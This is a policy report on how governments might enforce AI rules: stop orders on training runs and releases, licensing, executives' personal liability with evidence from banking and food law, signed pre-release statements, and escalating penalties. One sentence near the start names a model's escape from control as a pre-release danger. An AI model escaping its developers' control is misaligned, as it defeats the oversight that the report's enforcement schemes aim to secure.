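Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, goes further than the leaked draft in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. He proposes that the government be able to block risky training as well as releases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five principles from the essay, including evaluators who work inside developers and have employee-like access, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI. The limit might require a developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

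A power to stop training would address dangers that arise before release, such as the theft of a model or its escape from control. The threat to use it is also more credible than the threat of a recall in one respect, because no customer depends on a model that is still being trained. But officials who believe they are in a race with China may be just as reluctant to stop a training run as prosecutors were to seek the conviction of a large bank.

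A fixed waiting period partly avoids this problem. Nobody has to decide whether to punish a particular company, and no company falls behind its domestic rivals by obeying. The enforcer would still need to find out what a developer does with a model internally, and "much stronger" would need a definition that developers can't easily get around. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests starting with a simpler measure, a compulsory temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. The group thinks the government could impose one today with little preparation.

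#### The European power

The EU already has the power to stop a model, which American legislators are debating, and the European Commission can use it without first proving to a court that disaster is imminent. The AI Act also allows milder steps. The AI Office can first open a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and the Commission can make any commitments the developer offers legally binding.

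These powers concern the European market and don't expressly cover a training run in Texas. Withdrawing a leading American model would also hurt the European businesses that use it. After the June order, some European lawmakers complained that Washington had a "kill switch" over technology they depend on, and they would be unlikely to welcome the Commission having one too. The Commission will find it easier to delay a new model than to withdraw one that millions of Europeans already use, so it should try to finish its most serious investigations before a model is released.

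### Whether licensing protects the largest developers

Critics often suspect that large AI companies ask for strict rules to keep out competitors. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted this accusation when Anthropic published its June framework, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also contributed to the 2023 paper on licensing, though so did many academics.

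The concern is reasonable. A $20 million licence application would cost the hypothetical developer 0.1% of its yearly revenue, but would cost a rival with $500 million in revenue 4%. A three-month wait also harms a young company spending investors' money more than one with other products to sell.

Size thresholds protect the smallest companies. Anthropic's June framework would apply only to developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending, according to Quartz (2026), and only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. This would exempt nearly all start-ups, but also a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply. Fees proportional to revenue and a deadline for the regulator's decision would reduce the burden on companies just above the threshold.

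Licensing that keeps out new companies would also eventually make licences harder to suspend. A regulator could suspend one of ten frontier developers and its customers would go to the other nine, but suspending one of only two might be as hard as convicting KPMG, one of the four big accounting firms.

### Stopping a tool that an employer uses

A threat to stop a deployer from using a model is usually credible. If a state orders an employer to stop using an unlawful hiring tool, the staff can read applications themselves, as they did a few years earlier. No national interest is at stake and hardly anyone loses a job. The order also works against an employer that couldn't pay a large fine, because the employer only has to give up the convenience of the tool.

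That convenience may be worth little, so the order deters mainly by cutting off the gain from the violation. Suppose the hypothetical employer saves $40,000 a year by not checking its software. If the state finds out after three months and bars the tool until the employer checks it, the employer has saved $10,000. If the state takes three years, the employer has saved $120,000, and the state would also have to fine it to leave it worse off for having broken the law.

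Ordering the seller to suspend the product would affect every employer that uses it, but the disruption grows with the number of customers. A state could first stop new sales, which would hurt the seller immediately, and give existing customers 60 days to switch or install a corrected version. It should be more careful with tools whose sudden withdrawal could injure someone, such as software that helps a hospital decide which patients to see first. In those cases, the regulator could require a person to check every decision while the seller fixes the fault.

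State governments also buy a lot of software. A state could refuse to buy hiring tools from any seller that had failed an audit in the past two years, and resume buying once the seller passed one. Because many sellers compete for these contracts, the state could carry out the threat without leaving its agencies short of software.

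## Personal liability of executives

A fine or a stop order penalizes the company, but a manager decides whether to skip a safety test and can benefit from skipping it even when the company ends up worse off. Individual liability penalizes the responsible managers themselves, through measures such as fines, bans from corporate office or prison.

Suppose an executive owns 0.1% of an AI developer and will earn a $2 million bonus for releasing a model on time. If the EU fines the developer $600 million for skipping tests, and its market value falls by the same amount, the executive's shares lose $600,000. The executive is still $1.4 million better off, even if the fine was certain from the start. The other shareholders lose $599.4 million. A founder with a 10% stake would lose $60 million, so company fines cost founders who have kept large holdings far more than they cost a head of product with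 ordinary stock options, who loses very little.

A manager who cares only about money makes a separate calculation from the company's:

a manager complies if q × (1 − c) × L ≥ b

Here b is the manager's personal gain from the violation, q is the chance that the authorities punish the manager, L is the personal penalty, and c is the share of that penalty someone else pays. A 25% chance of a $10 million fine would deter the executive, because the expected loss is $2.5 million. If the company reimburses 80% of the fine, the expected loss drops to $500,000 and the executive releases the model.

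### How managers escape the penalty

Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, lets a company promise to cover its managers' legal costs and penalties (an indemnity) if they acted in good faith and reasonably believed that they were serving the company. Companies also buy insurance for their directors and officers. These policies usually exclude deliberate fraud, but the exclusion often applies only after a final judgment, and most cases settle before then. In *Outside Director Liability* (2006), Black, Cheffins and Klausner found only 13 cases since 1980 in which outside directors of listed US companies had paid any of their own money.

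British financial companies are not allowed to insure against the regulator's fines or pay those imposed on their staff. An employer can still offset the financial loss from a penalty, though not prison time, in less visible ways. When the EU capped bankers' bonuses, banks raised fixed pay. An AI developer could do the same for any post that carries legal risk.

Responsibility is also hard to trace to individuals in large organisations. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), a review by the regulator that supervises British banks and insurers, quotes a parliamentary commission's complaint that senior bankers escaped blame for the financial crisis by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. At an AI developer, biological weapons tests could be skipped without any one person deciding to skip them, if one team cut the testing budget, another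 shortened the schedule, and a third approved the release after reading a summary.

Companies under pressure may also punish whoever is most visible. Pozner, Mohliver and Moore studied American companies that had to correct their accounts, comparing those just small enough to be exempt from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's rules on internal financial controls with those just over the size limit. The exempt companies replaced their chief executives more often but were no more likely to replace their finance chiefs, who are more directly responsible for the accounts, so the dismissals look largely symbolic. A developer could likewise dismiss a well-known head of safety after an incident and keep the people who had overruled that person.

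### Six forms of individual liability

| Legal form | What it demands or takes away | What the authorities must usually show |
|---|---|---|
| Signed certification (US Sarbanes-Oxley Act) | The chief executive and finance chief sign that the accounts are accurate | For criminal penalties, that the signer knew the statement was false |
| Assigned responsibilities (UK finance) | A named manager must take reasonable steps to control each major area of risk | The company broke a rule in that area, and the manager did not take reasonable steps |
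| Responsible officer (US food and drug law) | Managers must prevent violations in the activities they control | A violation happened, and the manager had the power to prevent or correct it |
| Pay clawback | The manager returns past pay or loses deferred bonuses | It varies; for listed US companies, an error in the accounts that inflated pay is enough |
| Ban from office | The manager can't hold senior posts in the industry | The manager is unfit for them |
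| Prison | The manager's freedom | In most cases, knowledge or intent, beyond reasonable doubt |

Clawback alone is a weak deterrent. An executive who has to return a $2 million bonus loses only what the violation brought in, and keeps all of it if nobody finds out. Clawback works better when the company holds back several years of pay. If the company could cancel $10 million in deferred bonuses, a 20% chance of detection would be enough to deter the executive.

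Withheld pay can also far exceed a regulator's fine. Jes Staley, a former chief executive of Barclays, misled Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. He was fined £1,107,306 in 2025, according to Financial Reporter's *FCA signals tougher approach to individual fines in enforcement shake-up* (2026), and banned from senior finance posts. Barclays had already withheld £17.8 million of his bonuses and shares, 16 times the fine.

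### What bankers did when they had less to lose

The best evidence that personal liability changes conduct comes from nineteenth-century New England. Traditionally, a wife's property came under her husband's control when they married, so his creditors could take much of it if his bank failed. New laws protected the wife's property, but only for couples who married after the change. If a banker had $20,000 and his wife had $30,000, the couple might lose $50,000 under the old rules but only $20,000 under the new ones.

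*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) used this difference to study New England banks between 1867 and 1880. Banks whose managers had married after a new law borrowed more relative to their capital, were slower to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were strongest for bankers whose liability had fallen most.

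Wedding dates weren't random, and bankers who married later may have been younger or bolder, but that wouldn't easily explain why the effects grew with the amount of property protected. The study also measures what banks did, which few studies of individual liability do. Its main limitation for AI is that these bankers stood to lose their own money if the bank failed, whether or not they had broken a rule. It therefore supports making executives share in the losses they cause more than it supports making them sign compliance forms.

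### Whether signatures improve company accounts

Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires chief executives and chief financial officers to personally certify their company's accounts and vouch for its internal controls. *Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* explains that Section 906 adds a second certification, with criminal penalties for knowing or wilful violations. Wilfully signing a false certification can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $5 million fine.

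In the summer of 2002, the SEC ordered the heads of 947 large companies to swear that their accounts were accurate. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem found that investors did not react to the certifications. Haslem explained that the market "had already sorted out which were good or bad" (quoted in Florida State University, 2007). Investor reaction is a poor test of deterrence because share prices reflect what investors learned, not whether managers took more care before signing.

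Companies' accounts provide better evidence. After the rules took effect, companies became less likely to report profits that only just met or beat forecasts, a pattern that can indicate manipulation. But Congress reformed auditing at the same time, and Enron's collapse had frightened companies, so we can't attribute the whole change to executives' signatures.

Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company, was the first chief executive tried for false certification. A jury acquitted him in 2005 even though five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud. Prosecutors can use a signature to prove that an executive made a statement, but they must also prove that the executive knew it was false.

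### Ten years of named managers in British finance

Since March 2016, the UK's Senior Managers Regime has required banks to give named senior managers written responsibility for particular areas, such as finances or technology. Regulators approve these managers before they start. If a bank breaks a rule, the regulators can look up who was responsible for that area and ask what reasonable steps that person took. The parliamentary commission had argued that no one is accountable unless responsibility rests with an individual.

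In the PRA's survey, 94% of senior managers thought that the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. The PRA advises caution, since regulated companies were answering their own regulator. In a separate survey, the share of bank employees who agreed that their leaders take responsibility, especially when things go wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. However, the group of employees surveyed widened over time, and there was no comparison group.

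Pay records are closer to a measure of conduct. Between 2014 and 2018, companies reported cutting the bonuses of the people responsible after nearly 400 serious events. The PRA could not show that the regime had made these cuts larger or more frequent.

Australia has a similar regime for banks. *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?* draws on a survey and 41 interviews at 15 organisations and reports that executives felt more accountable and managed risks more actively. This evidence, too, is mostly self-reported.

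British regulators rarely punish anyone under the regime. Sheen, in *SM&CR sparks just one enforcement action in nearly five years*, reports that the FCA had opened 34 investigations by then. According to Linklaters' *How likely is it that any given SMF holder is under FCA investigation?*, open investigations cover about one in 5,000 senior management posts. That figure includes all managers, most of whom presumably follow the rules, so it doesn't measure a rule-breaker's chance of punishment. Companies also seem reluctant to report misconduct. In about four and a half years, they notified the PRA of only 16 disciplinary cases against senior managers, across some 7,850 posts.

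The approval stage may achieve more than the penalties. In the year to September 2020, the PRA received 1,360 applications and companies withdrew 98. The PRA had never formally rejected an application by then, so some companies probably withdrew candidates whom the regulators doubted.

Failures to disclose are easier to prove than bad judgement. In 2026 the FCA decided to fine Carlos Fuenmayor, chief executive of the bank BancTrust, £99,600 for not disclosing three matters to it, including an American investigation (Mondaq's *FCA decides to fine Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor £99,600 for disclosure failings*). He has challenged the decision before a tribunal (Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor*). Cases can also take many years. Three former executives of Carillion, a construction company that collapsed in January 2018, were fined in early 2026, although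 those cases fell under other rules.

The UK government wants to halve the regime's administrative burden while keeping senior managers accountable. Its *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) proposes to remove from statute the yearly certification of staff below the top level, and to let companies appoint some senior managers without prior approval. Companies had complained of thousands of individual assessments that added little. An AI law could avoid a similar burden by naming a few accountable people at the top rather than certifying everyone who works on a model.

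### Criminal cases against managers

In 1975 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, because rodents had contaminated food in a Baltimore warehouse. Park, who was fined $250, had told his staff to deal with the problem, but it continued. Prosecutors had to prove only that his position gave him the authority and responsibility to prevent or correct the violation, not that he intended it. A manager can still argue that he was powerless to prevent or correct a violation.

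Later sentences have been harsher. In 2015 a judge sentenced the owner of an Iowa egg company and his son to three months each in prison for their part in a salmonella outbreak, although prosecutors had not shown that either knew the eggs were contaminated. Under the Clean Water Act, a railway manager in Alaska got six months in prison after a worker on his project broke an oil pipeline with a digger. The manager was at home at the time, but prosecutors needed to prove only negligence.

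Subordinates sometimes receive heavier sentences than senior executives. In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Don Blankenship, who ran the company that owned the mine, got a year in prison and a $250,000 fine for conspiring to break safety rules. The jury acquitted him of more serious charges of misleading investors. The mine's security chief got three years for lying to investigators and trying to destroy documents. In the Volkswagen emissions scandal, a US court sentenced a manager to seven years in prison. US prosecutors also charged the former chief executive, but he stayed in Germany, which doesn't extradite its citizens to the United States.

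These cases prove that prosecutors can convict managers, but not that the convictions made other managers more careful. Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) reviewed the research for *Corporate Crime Deterrence* but had too little data to estimate how laws affect offending by individuals.

Researchers have partly filled the gap with survey experiments. They typically describe an invented situation, such as a chance to fix prices, vary the likely penalties, and ask people what they would do. Paternoster and Simpson (1996), in *Sanction Threats and Appeals to Morality*, put such scenarios to business students. Threats of punishment reduced the stated willingness to offend among students with weak moral objections to the crime, while students with strong objections hardly considered the penalties. This suggests that personal penalties matter most for managers with weak moral objections, whom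 a company should worry about most. But respondents face no punishment and earn no bonus for an imagined offence, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how real executives would respond.

### Caution, concealment and empty posts

When the UK introduced its regime, bankers feared "heads on sticks" and trouble recruiting senior staff, according to Jones of Reuters. The PRA found that the early nervousness had faded, but some people still worried that companies would choose new managers who resembled the old ones. Companies were also nervous about hiring anyone with an adverse comment in a reference. The EU's bonus cap didn't drive talented executives out of banking, though it didn't put them at risk of prison.

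An executive who could go to prison if a model causes a disaster, but who gains little from its benefits to the public, has a reason to wait too long before releasing or using it. That delay might be acceptable at a frontier developer, since the aim is to slow down releases that skip safety tests, but it could lead a hospital to refuse software that would have helped patients.

The threat of prison can also encourage concealment, as the security chief at Upper Big Branch showed. In the New England study, however, the bankers with less liability were slower to admit losses. A banker who will have to pay for a growing loss has reason to stop it early, while a manager who faces prison for something that has already happened gains more by hiding it. Leniency for prompt reports therefore makes sense for managers as well as for companies.

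Head of safety is the post most likely to stay empty, because few sensible people would accept criminal liability for a release that somebody else could approve over their objection. Liability should fall on whoever has the power to decide, so if an executive overrules the head of safety's recorded objection, the executive should be liable for the result and the head of safety should not.

### What AI laws and bills ask of executives

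State laws on frontier models mainly impose civil penalties on companies. SB 53 prohibits false statements, but according to the California State Assembly, late amendments exempted those that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption is fair to developers whose forecasts turn out to be wrong, but it also makes vague claims about safety harder to punish, though not false claims that a particular test took place. Executives who lie to investors can still face prosecution under general fraud laws.

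California had considered personal certification before, in a draft of SB 1047, the bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The draft required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign a yearly certificate of compliance under penalty of perjury (California Legislature). Covering a whole year's compliance with one signature is crude, because the signer can't have checked everything and will rely on assurances from subordinates.

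The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would require large developers to have internal governance practices that ensure they follow their safety frameworks. Developers that broke its rules would ordinarily face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the Commerce Department could also restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and that wilfully violating such an order would be a crime. An executive who kept a model running despite an order might therefore be prosecuted, but that clause would not cover skipping tests beforehand. The bill would also stop states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk, which might prevent California from reviving its certificate.

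Other proposals go further. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Baker (2026), in *Like drunk drivers, AI CEOs should be criminally liable*, argues that existing criminal law covers the damage AI can cause and that prosecutors should be ready to use it. Sanders (2026) wants to prosecute chief executives "when their products break the law".

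Taken literally, Sanders' rule would be stricter than the one that convicted Park, who could have argued that he was powerless to prevent the violation. Tsetis (2026), in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, would punish executives who knowingly put the public at risk. That is fairer, but it rewards executives for avoiding learning about the risks. Requiring them to sign specific statements would help, because an executive who has to read and sign a list of missing tests can't later claim ignorance.

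### Who would sign what before a release

Each person should sign only for facts that they control and that somebody else can check. A frontier developer might need five statements:

| Signer | Statement | How an inspector could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Head of training | This list includes every version of the model and every large training run behind it | Compare the list with computing logs |
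| Head of testing | My team ran every promised test on the version we are releasing, except those listed here | Match the test records to that version |
| Head of security | The promised protections for the model's weights are working, except those listed here | Examine access records and try to get past the protections |
| Executive in charge of the release | The safety framework permits this release, or I have approved a departure from it for the reasons given | Read the objections and the record of the decision |
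| Chief executive | I have read the other four statements and know of no serious risk that they leave out | Interview staff and read internal messages |

Suppose the framework promises 24 tests and the team has run only 12 by the release date. The head of testing lists the 12 missing tests. The executive in charge can delay the release or sign a decision to depart from the framework, and the chief executive has to read that decision before the model is released. If the head of testing instead falsely signs that all 24 tests were run, anyone who checks will find no records for 12 of them.

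Honest mistakes should lead to a correction and perhaps a fine for the company. A manager who didn't take reasonable steps to check a statement could lose deferred pay, and one who knowingly signed a false statement could also face a ban from similar posts. If backchecks had a 30% chance of exposing the false statement, an executive with $7 million in deferred pay would face an expected loss of $2.1 million, slightly more than the executive's $2 million bonus. The law would have to bar the developer from reimbursing the executive. Prison is best reserved for deliberate lies about serious dangers, where prosecutors can prove knowledge.

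A signature should cover only one version of a model, since a developer can change the model the next day. A major update would require new signed statements, as would using a powerful model inside the company before its release.

At an employer with 40 staff that uses a hiring tool, the owner or personnel manager alone could sign a statement once a year that applicants receive notice, that a person reviews contested rejections, and that somebody has checked the tool since its settings last changed. An executive at the company that sells the tool would sign for the tests of the product itself, which the employer can't check.

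AI agents that act without human approval are harder to fit into this scheme. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that holding someone responsible assumes that the person can foresee and control the risk, and that autonomous systems weaken both abilities. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) describes a review by Britain's FCA which found that managers may struggle to show they took reasonable steps when an AI system acts largely by itself. A bank manager can't predict every payment an agent will make, but can decide which accounts it may use, how much it may spend without approval and who can switch it off, and could reasonably sign for those limits.

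## Escalating and combining penalties

A regulator that can inspect, fine, suspend and prosecute has to decide how to combine those powers. It can impose the same penalty on every violator, or start with a warning and treat a company more harshly each time it fails to improve. There is less research on combining tools than on single tools, but most of it supports combining them.

### What the pooled studies found

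The 2014 review by Simpson and colleagues covered 106 studies of corporate crime, which they defined broadly enough to include late paperwork. They averaged each tool's effects separately for individuals, companies and regions. Sixteen of the 25 averages pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant and none was strong. No average for punishments alone was significant.

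This doesn't prove that punishment fails, because most of the averages rest on fewer than ten studies and mix very different penalties and offences. The estimates could also be biased in either direction. Regulators tend to punish the worst companies, which makes penalties look less effective than they are. But Simpson and colleagues also found that weaker studies, such as those without statistical controls, reported more deterrence than stronger ones, so some of the apparent benefit may not be real.

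The review grouped inspections with agency budgets and deregulation in a category called regulatory policy. Eight results from comparisons between groups of companies showed a statistically significant deterrent effect on average. Eighteen correlational results showed a slight effect in the opposite direction, which could be due to chance.

Studies that measured several kinds of enforcement together had more consistent results. The average correlation between enforcement and lower offending was 0.114 for companies and 0.096 for individuals. Both were statistically significant but small. For companies, differences in enforcement account for about 1.3% of the variation in offending.

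Four of the same researchers then published a narrower analysis, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), using 80 results from 58 studies. Among single tools, only regulatory policy significantly reduced offending by companies, and that finding varied with the type of study. Combined tools significantly reduced offending by both companies and individuals. The researchers concluded that regular inspections with some education for the industry may help substantially, but a mixture of tools will probably help most.

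The two analyses share authors and draw on the same field of research, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. 3ie, an organisation that grades research reviews, has high confidence in the review by Simpson and colleagues but low confidence in the later one by Schell-Busey and colleagues. A study that counts inspections, fines and prosecutions together may also find more deterrence simply because it measures enforcement more completely.

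The criminologist John Braithwaite's reply to the 2016 analysis, *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016), called its conclusions credible despite the limited data. Braithwaite noted that the analysis left open which mixture works best and how to combine punishment with persuasion. He wanted researchers to measure harm as well as lawbreaking, because policymakers value workplace safety rules mainly for preventing deaths and injuries. An AI regulator that took this advice would count wrongly rejected job applicants and stolen models as well as missing documents.

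The Campbell team planned to add studies from 2012 to 2018 and hoped to report by August 2021 (Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson, 2020, *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence*), but 3ie lists the update as ongoing. A newer review of 35 studies, *Stimulating Regulatory Compliance and Ethical Behavior of Organizations* (Ishwardat, van Steenbergen and colleagues, 2024), found mixed results for sanctions and better results for inspections. It adds only a little to the evidence because the researchers didn't search the literature systematically.

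### Why companies comply when penalties look too small

Many companies break the law far less often than they would if they cared only about expected penalties. *Regulatory dealing* describes this puzzle in American pollution control, where the EPA rarely pursues the violations it sees and the expected penalty is small compared with the cost of complying, yet companies comply much of the time. Economists call this the Harrington paradox, after Winston Harrington, who proposed an explanation in 1988.

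Part of the puzzle may come from lumping minor and serious violations together. In Gujarat, plants slightly over a pollution limit faced little risk of punishment, but extreme polluters risked closure.

In Harrington's explanation, the penalty depends on a company's record. The regulator divides companies into two groups. It rarely inspects the first group and fines violators there lightly, but it moves any company it catches into the second group, which faces frequent inspections and larger fines. A company can leave the second group only after an inspector finds it complying.

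Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested this scheme in a laboratory. In one version, complying cost $200 a round in experimental currency. Participants in the first group faced a 20% chance of inspection and a $50 fine. Those in the second group faced a 50% chance of inspection and a $300 fine, and if inspectors found them complying, they had a 90% chance of returning to the first group.

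The expected fine in the second group is only $150, which is less than the cost of complying. But complying also brings a chance of escape:

a closely watched company complies if p × F + r × V ≥ g

As before, p is the chance of punishment, F is the fine and g is what the company saves by violating. The chance that complying gets the company released is r, and V is what release is worth to it. Here r is 45% (50% × 90%), and V is about $250 if each round has a 90% chance of leading to another. The left side is then about $262, so the company complies. If inspectors released only 10% of the companies they found complying, the company would violate instead, because complying would rarely get it released.

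A company that follows its best strategy breaks the rule in the first group and obeys it in the second. It spends about 31% of its time in the second group, and the regulator inspects it in about 29% of rounds. If the regulator inspected every company at that rate and always charged $300, the expected fine would be only $88 and no company would comply.

The theory predicted no compliance in the first group and full compliance in the second, but the rates among the 114 students in the experiment were 11% and 63%. Moving violators into a closely watched group clearly changed behaviour, though results from students who earned about $13 each can't show how strongly companies would react.

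Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that the theory's result may not hold if companies' compliance costs differ and the regulator doesn't know them. *Regulatory dealing* offers another explanation for the EPA's leniency, in which the agency tolerates some violations to get better compliance elsewhere.

#### Stretching a small number of inspections

Suppose a state has 2,000 employers that use hiring software and can inspect 200 a year. Each employer saves $40,000 a year by not checking its software and faces a $100,000 fine. If the state inspects at random, an employer that breaks the rule has a 10% chance of being caught, far below the 40% needed to deter it.

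If the state instead spends 100 inspections on employers it caught the year before, those 100 will comply. The other 1,900 can keep breaking the rules because only 100 inspections remain for them, so compliance rises from zero to 5%.

Combining inspections with audits would do much better. The state could require every employer it catches to pay for a yearly third-party audit for the next five years, and use all 200 of its own inspections on the rest. After five years, 1,000 employers would be under audit, even if none of the others had improved. This would work only if the auditors reported honestly, so the state would still need to choose them and recheck some of their work.

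Some of the evidence in *How to Punish a Corporation* suggests that a very low chance of punishment has no effect. If so, concentrating inspections on known violators makes even more sense, because spreading 200 inspections evenly might leave every employer's chance of punishment too low to deter violations.

If regulators watch habitual offenders more closely, those companies need a way to leave the watched group, because inspectors make mistakes. Cason and Gangadharan point out that if companies can never leave, and inspectors sometimes find innocent companies guilty, every company eventually ends up in the group. This is a real risk with AI models because tests of them are noisy.

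Inspectors can also look back at a violator's earlier conduct. In a tax experiment that Cason and Gangadharan describe, people complied more when getting caught cheating led to audits of earlier years than when it led to audits of later ones. Taxpayers who expected only future audits could cheat until they were caught and then behave for two years. Pollution regulators usually can't measure last year's emissions, but an AI developer can keep its old test records and copies of its models. An inspector who finds one skipped test could therefore check the previous ten releases.

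### Escalating fines under the US Clean Air Act

The EPA enforces air pollution rules with a version of Harrington's scheme. It labels plants with serious or repeated violations "high priority violators", inspects them more often and fines them more heavily. In 2011 a Texas oil refinery received this label after someone closed a valve that should have stayed open, causing a leak of benzene and other pollutants. After a smaller leak the next year, regulators doubled the fine because of the label. They removed the label in 2013, after the refinery had invested twice in pollution control.

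Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer built a mathematical model of how plants respond to this system in *Escalation of Scrutiny* (2020). They estimated that pollution damage would rise by 164% if regulators collected the same total in fines but charged all violators the same fines regardless of status. Without escalation, regulators would have to collect about six times as much in fines to keep the damage constant.

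Escalation is cheaper because it charges plants for failing to fix a problem. Blundell and colleagues illustrate this in their appendix with a plant that has just had its first violation. An immediate fine can't undo the violation, and the plant hasn't yet had time to buy new equipment. If the regulator instead threatens a fine only for failing to invest, the plant has the same reason to invest but pays no fine if it does. The drawback is that plants pay almost nothing for a first violation.

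In a 2018 working paper, Blundell and colleagues estimated that the label itself was also as costly to the average plant as a $10,900 fine every quarter, perhaps because it damaged the plant's local reputation. A typical investment in pollution control was as costly as a $480,000 fine. At that rate, a plant would have to escape the label for 11 years to recoup the investment, so the higher fines and extra inspections presumably matter too.

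These figures come from simulations, and no regulator has tested them by removing escalation. The researchers had about 2.3 million quarterly records from industrial plants but few detailed measurements of pollution, and they inferred most investments from the regulators' files. They also assumed that plants correctly predict what regulators will do. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the case for treating repeat offenders more harshly is fairly strong. In the same simulations, making fines escalate faster than they already do had only a small effect.

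New York's RAISE Act also escalates penalties, from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones, but both amounts are far below the $50 million that the hypothetical developer saves by skipping tests. Closer scrutiny could cost the developer much more than these fines. Suppose outside evaluators had to spend a week checking each of its four yearly releases, and each week's delay cost $19 million in lost revenue. Over two years, the delays would cost about $152 million. Together with a $1 million fine, that would deter the developer if it expected at least a 33% chance of punishment. None of the state laws on frontier models allows a regulator to impose such checks.

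### Responsive regulation

In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed that regulators start with education and persuasion, then move to warnings, penalties and finally the loss of a licence if a company doesn't respond. They drew the steps as a pyramid because they expected most cases to end near the bottom.

A regulator often can't tell why a company broke a rule. If the company misunderstood its duties, advice may be enough, and a fine might only cause resentment. Earnhart and Friesen cite studies in which threats and coercive enforcement reduced compliance with environmental rules. If the company broke the rule to save money, it will probably ignore the advice, which gives the regulator a good reason to punish it.

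Applied to AI, the steps might look like this:

| Step | Employer with an unlawful hiring tool | Frontier developer that skipped promised tests |
|---|---|---|
| Advice or warning | Explain the duties and give 60 days to comply | Order the tests and hold the release until they are done |
| Closer scrutiny | Yearly audits at the employer's expense | Outside evaluators check every release |
| Fine | A sum well above what the employer saved | A share of turnover |
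| Suspension | Bar the tool until an auditor approves it | Suspend the model or the next training run |
| Removal | Ban the employer from using such tools | Withdraw permission to develop frontier models |

After giving advice, the regulator has to return to check whether the company followed it. An office with 0.4 of an employee could send hundreds of notices but follow up on very few of them. Companies must also believe that the regulator will use the harsher steps. Braithwaite (2018) accepts that the evidence for deterrence is thin, but argues that deterrence can motivate companies to take part in strategies that work better.

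Regulators also need enough penalties of increasing severity. SB 53 gives California's Attorney General little beyond a capped fine, and nothing harsher to use against a developer that treats the fine as a cost of business. The European Commission has several penalties, up to withdrawal of the model.

A company's record can help a regulator decide how to respond to a violation. Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers*, reviewed 33 studies that followed companies over time. Many companies offended occasionally, some chronically, and others never. Kluin and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps breaking one kind of rule may lack expertise, while one that breaks many kinds may have a deeper problem in its culture or structure. Training might help the first company but probably not the second.

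Braithwaite (2022) has since argued, in *Maximal Accountability with Minimally Sufficient Punishment*, for involving more people in each case while punishing them less. He would hold to account everyone who was responsible, including executives, auditors, and any of the company's suppliers and customers who were implicated. If a hiring tool discriminated, the employer, the seller and the auditor who approved it would each have to explain their part and correct it, and the regulator would punish them only as much as needed to make them do so.

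Direct evidence for responsive regulation is limited. Simpson and colleagues think their results for combined tools are consistent with it, but they had too few studies to test it properly. Research on the Clean Air Act supports treating repeat offenders more harshly, but doesn't show that regulators should start with advice.

#### When the first violation is too dangerous

A gentle first response makes little sense if one violation could be catastrophic. Suppose that releasing a model without its promised tests creates a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of a disaster that does $100 billion of damage. If the regulator sends a warning and gives the developer 60 days to respond, the expected damage over that period is about $16 million. A faulty hiring tool could also do real harm in 60 more days, but a regulator can order the employer to reconsider the applicants it rejected.

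This objection is correct, but only as an argument against leaving the danger in place. A short stop order that ends once the developer has run its tests would remove the danger without punishing anyone, and the regulator could decide about fines later. A developer that made an honest mistake would lose a few days of sales, and would face a fine and closer scrutiny if it repeated the mistake.

#### When the regulator is too close to the industry

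Responsive regulation also gives officials a lot of discretion, which a captured regulator can misuse. A regulator is captured when it starts to serve the industry it oversees, for example because its staff hope to work there later. It can then keep offering advice for years and call it responsive regulation. Outsiders will find it hard to distinguish this from patience with a company that is trying to improve.

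Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat in negotiations and the right to bring cases themselves. That would be difficult with frontier developers, whose files may contain details that could help someone build a weapon. A simpler safeguard would be a published rule that a second serious violation within three years leads to a fine unless the regulator publicly explains why it shouldn't. Officials would lose some flexibility but could still choose the first response and the size of the fine.

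### Duty, social pressure and competitors

Many companies also comply for reasons largely unrelated to punishment. Braithwaite and Makkai, in *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, interviewed 410 nursing home chief executives and compared their answers with official inspection records. Executives' beliefs about the chance of detection partly predicted whether their homes complied, but their beliefs about the chance and severity of punishment didn't. Detection may matter on its own because managers dislike having an inspector find them at fault.

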